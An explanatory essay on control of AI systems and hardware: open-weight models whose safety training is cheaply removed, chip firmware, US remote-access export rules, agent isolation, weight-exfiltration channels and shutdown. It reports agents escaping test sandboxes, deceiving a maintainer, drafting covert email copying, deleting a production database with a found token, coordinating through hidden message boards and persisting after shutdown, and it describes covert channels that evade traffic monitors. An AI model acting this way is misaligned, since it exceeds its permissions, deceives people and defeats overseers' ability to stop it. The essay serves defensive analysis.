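|---|---|
| Delete my old holiday photos | Yes, though the agent should confirm which photos, because deletion may be permanent |
| Show me the messages my flatmate left on this laptop | No, because the messages are the flatmate's |
| Cancel my employer's orders with the password saved here | No, because the employer decides who may cancel them |
| Write a program to break into a hospital's network | No, because the harm falls on the hospital and its patients |

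Claiming to own the computer makes no difference to most requests, such as translating a letter or fixing a spreadsheet, because the model would help a stranger with them too. People are more likely to rely on the claim when the model would otherwise refuse, and those requests often affect someone else. Proof of ownership would not help much in these cases, because the objection is usually about the person's authority or the request's effects.

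The claim does support an owner's say over their own property. Owners can decide which programs run on their computer, whether a local model keeps a record of their conversations, and what happens to their files. An agent working in the owner's account can reasonably treat ordinary requests about those files as legitimate without further proof, just as the operating system does after a login.

Possession of the computer is an even better reason to let someone restrict an AI system than to let them extend what it may do. If someone at the computer tells an agent to stop or to leave a folder alone, obeying usually does little harm, even if that person is a guest. Exceptions include stopping an agent during a repair that would leave the computer unusable if interrupted. Granting a request to read more files, use more accounts or switch off a safeguard can do much more damage if the speaker is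 lying, so the agent needs better evidence than a statement about where the model runs.

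## Does holding the hardware give control of the AI system?

Someone who owns a computer may be able to make an AI model do as they ask even if they lack the authority to. The clearest example is a person who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. The developer of such a model has published its weights for anyone to download.

### Open weights on the owner's machine

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware controls every layer from the serving program down to the operating system, so they can change the model's instructions and leave out the gateway that would filter and log requests. They can also write the opening words of the model's reply so that it seems to have already agreed to help, and the model continues from there. If they disconnect the machine from the network, nobody else sees what they do.

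Retraining the model is also possible, and often cheap. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one GPU and less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights. The retrained model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests.

The developer's usage rules still have legal force, and a large company that breaks them risks a lawsuit. But the developer cannot technically enforce them on someone else's machine. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutions under the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on a Llama model. Meta called this unauthorised, but it could not recall the researchers' copy or switch it off.

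Many people can get the hardware needed for small models, and many organisations can get the hardware needed for large ones. Developers now often publish weights at about four bits each instead of sixteen, which shrinks a model with a trillion weights from 2 terabytes to about 500–600 gigabytes. A single server with eight GPUs can hold a model of that size.

| Open-weight model | Number of weights | Approximate file size | Hardware that can hold it |
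|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | 21 billion | 14 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 117 billion | 65 GB | One 80 GB data-centre GPU |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 1 trillion | 600 GB | One server with eight H200 GPUs |

Open models have improved since then. Observers saw Kimi K3, launched by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, as a major step towards closing the gap with the best proprietary models, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. US policymakers have since discussed restricting Chinese models on national security grounds. A ban could stop American companies from offering such a model to customers, but it would not disable copies already downloaded.

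A developer can still limit what the holder can do with a model by acting before the weights are published. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from a model's training data. The missing knowledge was hard to put back, even with 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. The model could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so a holder who already has the right documents can get around part of the protection.

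### The keys that the manufacturer keeps

Someone who owns Nvidia GPUs and runs open weights on them with no network connection still cannot freely rewrite some of the GPUs' low-level firmware, because they do not have the private key that signs it. Nvidia can also use that firmware to restrict what the owner does.

In February 2021, Nvidia limited what owners could do with the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers. To discourage people from buying the card to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, Nvidia made it detect mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another to stop owners from removing the limit. A few weeks later, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver without the limit, and owners who installed it could mine faster. By May 2022, the developers of one mining program claimed to have evaded the limit completely on most of the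 affected cards.

Nvidia could restrict cards it no longer owned, but it had to recognise the forbidden work from the calculations alone, and owners had a strong incentive to disguise it. Telling a permitted AI model from a forbidden one would probably be harder, because both consist largely of the same matrix multiplications.

A manufacturer can also withhold updates. This does not stop a chip that already works, and a person running a private model may not notice for months. But security flaws remain unfixed, and new AI software may eventually need a newer driver. The effect is greater for an owner who has to convince customers that the machine is trustworthy. Nvidia supplies the expected measurements for its GPUs and can revoke their certificates, so it can make a GPU fail remote attestation while the GPU still works normally.

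A manufacturer could stop a chip by doing nothing only if the chip needed regular permission to run. Some of the enclosures designed to resist tampering by whoever holds them would work this way, but the Chip Security Act would not require it.

### Renting chips without touching them

People can also control computation on hardware they have never seen. Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents 2,000 GPUs in Malaysia. Its engineers upload the training data and code and start the training run over the internet. The data centre's staff repair the machines and can cut the power, but the company decides what the chips calculate. Once it has downloaded the finished weights, it can run them on chips in China, and the Malaysian operator cannot take them back.

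Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power. The institute expected the share to reach about a third by the end of 2027. Nobody publishes a full count of rented chips, but Chinese companies' own statements suggest that the number is substantial.

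US export controls had focused on where chips went and who bought them. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the most advanced Nvidia chips could apparently rent them in a neighbouring country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, although the bureau is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

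Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the US that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of the Shenzhen company therefore counts. BIS decides each application case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

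A chip can come under the rule without moving, because legal control depends on who uses the chip as well as where it is. If a data centre in Thailand lawfully imports 1,000 H100s for local customers and later rents them all to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)". The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. At the same time, BIS abolished the export control on the weights of certain advanced models and the approval scheme for Data Center Validated End Users, along with their duty to report chip inventories. Both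 came from an earlier framework, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced.

### How much is 12 million?

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia gives the H100 a peak speed of about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. BIS adds up the values for all the chips involved. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates how much hardware it takes to exceed the threshold:

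| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much without a licence. However, the threshold is not especially low for a company that wants to train a model, because it limits how many chips the company can use at once but not how long it can use them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. A company renting 757 H100s, one below the limit, could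 use that many hours in about five months. The most advanced models of 2026 probably need far more, so the threshold is more likely to hold back companies at the frontier than those a year or two behind.

An operator could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. The rule therefore adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which it defines as sites connected by a network so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator gives one Chinese customer 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand. The sites provide about 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP respectively. If they are linked, the total is about 14.2 million and the operator needs a licence.

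Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out an ambiguity in this calculation. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from the same data centre, the rule does not make clear whether the operator has to add the chips together. A customer might also rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, for a total of 2,100. Each operator would be below the threshold unless the connections between the sites made them "linked", and the operators might not know about one another.

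Data centres inside the United States are a larger gap in the rule. National Law Review notes that a chip installed there has not been exported, so the rule's text does not cover a Chinese company that rents it. The US government can more easily access such a data centre and its records, but the customer can still download the weights it has trained.

### Checking the customer's customers

The rule depends on people in the supply chain knowing who uses the chips. Before selling to a foreign data centre, an exporter must get enough information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale.

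The checks may have to extend beyond the company that signs the rental contract. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule also covers a customer elsewhere that trains, helps to train or provides models for a company in a listed country. Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model for a bank in Shanghai. Even if the start-up has no Chinese owners, the data centre has to find out about the bank, and the exporter has to find out whether the data centre's checks would reveal it.

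Ownership records can help identify the renter, but they do not show what the chips are doing. This matters for the rule's main exception, which covers computing power used only for commercial recommender systems. A cluster that recommends videos during the day and trains a chatbot at night does not qualify. The operator might be unable to tell which of these the cluster is doing if the customer uses confidential computing. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends contracts that let operators audit customers and suspend or end their service.

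Katten also finds a contradiction in the exception. The regulation exempts recommender systems if the supplier files a report, but BIS's introduction to the rule seems to give existing operators only 90 days before they need a licence.

Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to the listed companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that applying by then is not enough, so an operator could miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide. Under the rule, operators who continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which would seriously affect a data centre that needs new Nvidia chips every few years.

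Chinese companies expected the rule to affect them quickly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of the company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad. The companies controlled the chips they rented, but only as long as someone was able and willing to rent to them.

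Stricter limits on renting may also make physical possession more valuable. Mint warns of a rush to smuggle chips from Malaysia into China. The remote-access rule and location checks such as those in the Chip Security Act therefore address different problems. A location check can detect that a chip has left Malaysia, but it can't detect that someone in Shenzhen is remotely using a chip that is still in Malaysia. Customer checks can identify that renter, though they will not find smuggled chips.

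### Does BIS have the power to regulate renting?

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, it reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. It confirmed this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, argued for it in a statement by saying that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (*Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). WilmerHale conclude that it is unclear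 whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule. BIS's support for the bill also suggests that it did not already have power over remote access.

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". Its case is strongest for new shipments. Export law can plainly cover sending a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia, and BIS has long attached conditions to what buyers do with exported goods. BIS also has some legal support for covering installed chips, because the law defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. It is less clear that a new rental customer is such a change when the operator keeps the chip and still uses it to sell computing time. The 2009 opinion suggests that it is not.

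BIS's claims about the past are harder to defend. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says that this phrase always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company was the buyer or remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies to report themselves if they broke the requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes such claims as "contestable". A company that relied on the earlier opinions could reasonably object that BIS had told the public something different.

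The rule's origin is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen with a BIS rule. WilmerHale see it as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The rule's origin does not make it unlawful, but BIS still has to process the licences and investigate violations, and its commitment to doing so may affect operators more than the legal arguments do.

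### Orders to a company that runs machines abroad

The remote-access rule lets the US government influence a Malaysian data centre because of the chips inside it. A government can also influence a machine in another country through the company that operates it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to comply with valid orders for data in their possession, custody or control, even if it is stored abroad. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails held on a server in Dublin.

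A French Senate inquiry into public procurement examined what this means for European customers. Microsoft had already promised to store and process its European cloud customers' data within Europe. On 10 June 2025, the inquiry's rapporteur, Dany Wattebled, asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened and that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded.

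His testimony is evidence that disclosure is legally possible, not that it has happened. It still shows that a data centre's location does not reliably indicate who can obtain the data. For an AI service, that data could include users' prompts, company documents and the weights of a model that a customer has adapted. Sanctions law creates a different risk, because it can require a US company to stop serving a named customer.

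Sovereign clouds are meant to avoid these problems by putting a local company in charge. France's SecNumCloud standard limits each shareholder from outside the European Union to 24% of a provider, and all such shareholders together to 39%. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, was set up to meet this standard while offering Microsoft's cloud software from data centres in France. Bleu's own staff run the machines, so a US order to Microsoft should not reach customer data that Microsoft neither holds nor controls.

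Bleu still depends on Microsoft for software updates. If those updates stopped, its existing service could probably continue for a while, but with a growing number of unrepaired flaws. Customers can reduce their dependence on any operator by encrypting stored data with keys only they hold. This is less useful for data that an AI model has to read, because the processor must decrypt it first. A trusted execution environment can hide that data from the operator's software, but the customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is usually American. A French operator that uses Nvidia chips must also follow the November rule, and would need a US licence to rent 758 H100s in Paris to a Chinese company.

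## What can an AI system affect beyond its own machine?

An AI agent can change things far from the machine it runs on, much as engineers in Shenzhen can run a training job on chips in Malaysia. What it can change depends on its network paths, its credentials (the passwords, keys and access tokens it can use) and the people who act on its output, so knowing which machine it runs on is not enough to predict its effects.

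A network path lets the agent send messages to another machine, and a credential makes that machine act on them. If someone runs a program the agent wrote or believes an email it sent, the effects can also spread to places where the agent has no network connection or credentials.

### An empty computer with two passwords

Suppose an employee wants an agent to help with office work but does not want it to have access to their files. They buy a second laptop, install only the agent, and save the passwords for their work email and the company's cloud account on it. The agent cannot open any document on the employee's usual laptop.

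The employee then asks the agent to remove some unused test servers. The agent logs in to the cloud provider, misreads a label and sends a command to delete the servers that run the company's online shop. The provider checks that the password is valid and that the account has permission to delete servers. Both checks succeed, so the provider deletes the servers, even though the command came from an otherwise empty laptop.

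The email password may also let the agent into accounts whose passwords nobody gave it, because many websites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. The agent can write to colleagues in the employee's name as well. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote, but never ran, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

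If the employee had instead put the agent on their usual laptop, with a cloud credential that could list servers but not delete them, the agent might have damaged the employee's files, but the shop would have been safe.

In April 2026, a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, explains that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and used it to send the deletion command. Railway's system handled the command as it would have handled one from any routine automated job.

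Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) notes that the token worked across the whole account. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. Railway later recovered the database and now allows 48 hours to undo deletions requested by programs, as it already did for dashboard deletions.

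Moving the PocketOS agent to a separate computer would not have helped if the token had moved with it. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) therefore recommends two precautions for OpenClaw, an agent program that people install on their own machines: running it in a dedicated virtual machine or on a separate device, and giving it its own accounts, with few permissions and no sensitive data. A firewall is not a substitute for restricting the agent's accounts because, as TechRadar's *Microsoft says OpenClaw is unsuited to run on standard personal or enterprise* points out, it does not automatically block actions that use approved credentials.

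### What each kind of isolation blocks

Operators can separate an agent from other systems in several ways, and often combine them.

| Method | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Other programs' memory, and any files or connections that the operating system denies to the agent | Flaws in the operating system, which the agent shares with other programs |
| Virtual machine | The host's files and programs | Flaws in the hypervisor, shared hardware and any network connection |
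| Separate computer | Other computers' memory and disks, except over a network | Every online service for which the agent has a credential |
| Filtered network | Connections to destinations that the operator has not approved | Anything the agent can do through an approved destination |
| Air gap (no network connection) | All commands and data sent over a network | Removable disks, equipment wired to the machine, and people who act on the output |

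A separate process is the lightest way to isolate an AI agent. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a version for running model-written code, with restricted access to files and the network. A virtual machine adds a separate operating system, and a separate computer adds its own hardware. None of these limits what the agent does through a connection the operator has left open.

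A filtered network limits this, but usually only by destination. If the approved list includes the cloud provider, the agent on the empty laptop can still delete the shop's servers, because the filter can check the address of an encrypted connection but not the command inside it. An approved service may also have wider network access than the agent, which the agent can use if it gains control of the service.

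An air gap would have protected the shop, but it would also have stopped the agent from reading email or managing servers. Air gaps suit work such as analysing a fixed set of documents, where a person can check the results before using them.

### The 2026 incidents

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted on outside systems. The three organisations were measuring how well the models could attack computers, and had switched off some of the safeguards that public versions have. Their accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*.

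| | Boundary that the testers assumed | What the agents reached | What the testers changed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Virtual computers with no internet access, apart from a shared internal service that supplied software | The internet, an OpenAI research cluster and parts of the AI platform Hugging Face | More isolated test machines, tighter control of internet access and model weights, and more monitoring of the models' reasoning |
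| Anthropic | A simulated network with no internet access | Systems at three organisations, including a database with several hundred rows of real data | Continuous monitoring of test records and stricter checks on outside suppliers |
| AISI | Virtual machines separate from AISI's other systems, with internet access deliberately left on | Real people and an open-source software project | Finer network controls, live monitoring and limits on scope set in advance |

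The boundaries failed for different reasons. OpenAI's agents broke through controls meant to keep them off the internet. In Anthropic's tests, a misunderstanding with a supplier had left the connection open, and neither company knew. AISI's virtual machines held, but the agents used the internet access they had been given for purposes AISI had not anticipated.

Anthropic's case also shows why a written instruction is a poor boundary. Its instructions told the models they had no internet access, so the models mostly assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. One older model continued its attack after recognising that a target was real, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. But testers can avoid misinforming models about their internet access by checking the connection before a test starts.

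These actions were rare in Anthropic's tests and more common in AISI's. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. The two rates are not comparable, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is outside these test conditions.

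In AISI's most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

An agent can also reach people without breaking into any computer system. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had asked to invent and perform tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

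Most of this evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) provides an independent check on part of OpenAI's account. METR, which evaluates AI models, took no payment for the review but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The review covered 26 June to 13 July. It left out the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned fixes, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about both.

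### Bandwidth as a physical limit

Even an agent with a valid credential and an open connection cannot send data faster than the connection carries it. The minimum time for a transfer is

time = size in bits / bits per second

Transferring one terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 250 years at 1 kilobit per second.

| What leaves | 1 gigabit per second | 1 megabit per second | 1 kilobit per second |
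|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte of weights | 2.2 hours | 93 days | About 250 years |
| A 500-character command | 4 millionths of a second | 4 thousandths of a second | 4 seconds |
| A 256-bit key | Under a millionth of a second | About a quarter of a thousandth of a second | A quarter of a second |

Slow links, which the SL5 plan would use to protect weights, therefore do almost nothing to stop a destructive command. They don't protect keys either. If a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup, the agent only needs to send the key, which takes a quarter of a second on the slowest link in the table.

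Even very slow hidden channels matter for the same reason. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that cooperating programs on separate GPUs in one server can exchange 20 bits per second through effects on shared memory hardware. At that speed, sending a 256-bit key takes about 13 seconds, and sending a terabyte takes more than 12,000 years.

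An operator should calculate the limit for the smallest version of the model that a thief would want. Compressing the weights from 16 bits each to 4 would cut the time needed to send them at 1 megabit per second from 93 days to 23. The limit should also apply to all the cluster's outgoing links combined, because ten links at that speed would cut the 23 days to just over two.

A limit on connection speed is strongest when it comes from the hardware. An intruder with administrative access can raise a limit set in software, but cannot make a slow cable interface run faster than its design allows. Legitimate users share the same link, so the limit slows them too. One kilobit per second is enough for one person reading a chatbot's reply but not for a commercial service.

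### Recording traffic at the cluster's edge

A busy AI service needs fast links, so an inspector may have to check what crosses them instead of slowing them down. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a recording device for every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device is meant for agreements that require an operator to show an inspector, perhaps from a rival country, that a cluster did only the work the operator declared.

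The procedure has four main steps:

1. The device overwrites parts of each data packet that the operator could fill freely, such as port numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. This removes two places to hide a message.
2. It hashes the contents of the packets and sends the inspector only the hashes. The operator keeps the contents.
3. Later, the inspector selects some hashes, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure verification facility, which checks it against the hashes.
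4. The facility reruns the declared work and checks that it gives the recorded outputs, without showing the data to the inspector.

Some of the overwritten values have to be random, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them. So that neither side can control these values, the operator and inspector each commit to a number before seeing the other's. The device then compares the two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

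The two sides also do not need to trust the same processor, because passive splitters in the optical fibre copy the light signal and let each side see what the other's equipment sends. The operator can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector can confirm that nobody has changed them.

If the device works, it can show that the declared work accounts for the traffic on the recorded cables. An operator who secretly trained a model would then struggle to send out a terabyte of weights unnoticed. The recording cannot rule out secret training, because the results might never leave the building. It also cannot detect a radio transmitter or an unrecorded cable, so someone still has to inspect the site.

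The largest remaining gap is in the model's own replies. Rounding on GPUs can make the same request produce slightly different outputs, so the verification facility has to tolerate small differences. An operator could use these to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, according to Cankaya and colleagues. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could then leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

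At that rate, a terabyte would take about 56 hours. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is fully busy and the operator controls every reply. Making the calculations exactly repeatable could close most of the gap, and some recent serving software can already do this under fixed conditions.

An operator could also send messages by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 real failures a day in such a cluster, and each fake one could convey up to 13 bits through the point where it cuts off a reply. At that rate, an operator could send about 1,250 bits a day, which is too few to steal model weights but enough for four 256-bit keys.

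Nobody has tested the complete design in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues point out that other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, and estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Baker and colleagues suggest other methods for detecting secret work that stays inside the cluster, including tapping the connections between chips and using power meters to help estimate how much computing took place.

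The recording also serves as evidence after the fact. An agent's command to delete a company's servers would pass through the device like any other message, and the inspector would receive the command's hash.

### What does cutting the power stop?

Someone with physical access can stop an agent from sending further commands by cutting the machine's power, provided that no battery or second supply takes over. This works without the agent's cooperation, which is important because the Associated Press reports that Anthropic's review of the AISI incident found it was very difficult to turn Mythos 5 away from its attack, even after the model was told that it was dealing with real people.

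Suppose the employee with the empty laptop notices the missing servers, unplugs the laptop and removes the battery. The agent's program stops, but the servers do not come back, and any emails it sent are already in other people's inboxes. If it scheduled a nightly job at the cloud provider, the job will still run. If it started a second copy of itself on a rented server, that copy is still running. The model itself may be running in a data centre, where unplugging the laptop does not affect it.

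Some systems are designed to survive the loss of a machine. Cluster software often restarts a failed program on another server. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes a Cloudflare design in which the agent runs in a small virtual machine that disappears when its task ends, while its saved state remains in separate storage. A new virtual machine can continue from that state. The temporary machine limits damage to the host, but an operator who wants to stop the agent permanently also has to delete the saved state or block access to it.

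The 2026 incidents show how activity can continue after a partial shutdown. One agent left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used after its run had ended. AISI then ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its first alert. It later worked with GitHub, the software platform involved, to clear up what remained.

When OpenAI rebuilt the affected internal service in early July, it also erased messages that its agents had been leaving for one another. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents regained internet access and restored their message board on 8 July, the same date it gives for the rebuilt service. An internal team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the people leading the July response did not understand its significance and repaired the service without knowing everything the agents were using it for.

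For a shutdown to be complete, the operator needs to know in advance:

- every machine that runs the agent or stores its weights, including backups and machines that would start automatically as replacements;
- every credential the agent can use or create, and who can revoke it;
- every scheduled job, email rule and app permission that would remain active without the agent;
- every other agent or person likely to continue its work;
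- which of its actions someone can undo, and by when.

Revoking credentials often requires help from another company. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, after its investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. An operator without a contact at the other company might spend hours finding someone able to cancel a token while a copy of the agent continued to use it.

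Microsoft notes that a full backup of OpenClaw includes its tokens and credentials, so restoring one after an attack could bring back stolen tokens that still work. A backup of only the agent's working files omits the credentials but may still contain instructions that an attacker planted.

The operator should keep the list and the agent's activity logs on a different machine, because cutting the power erases anything stored only in memory. The list can still be incomplete if the agent opened an account that nobody recorded, or if a thief copied the weights. The operator can find some of these gaps by shutting down a test agent and checking over the next few days whether its accounts or scheduled jobs are still active.
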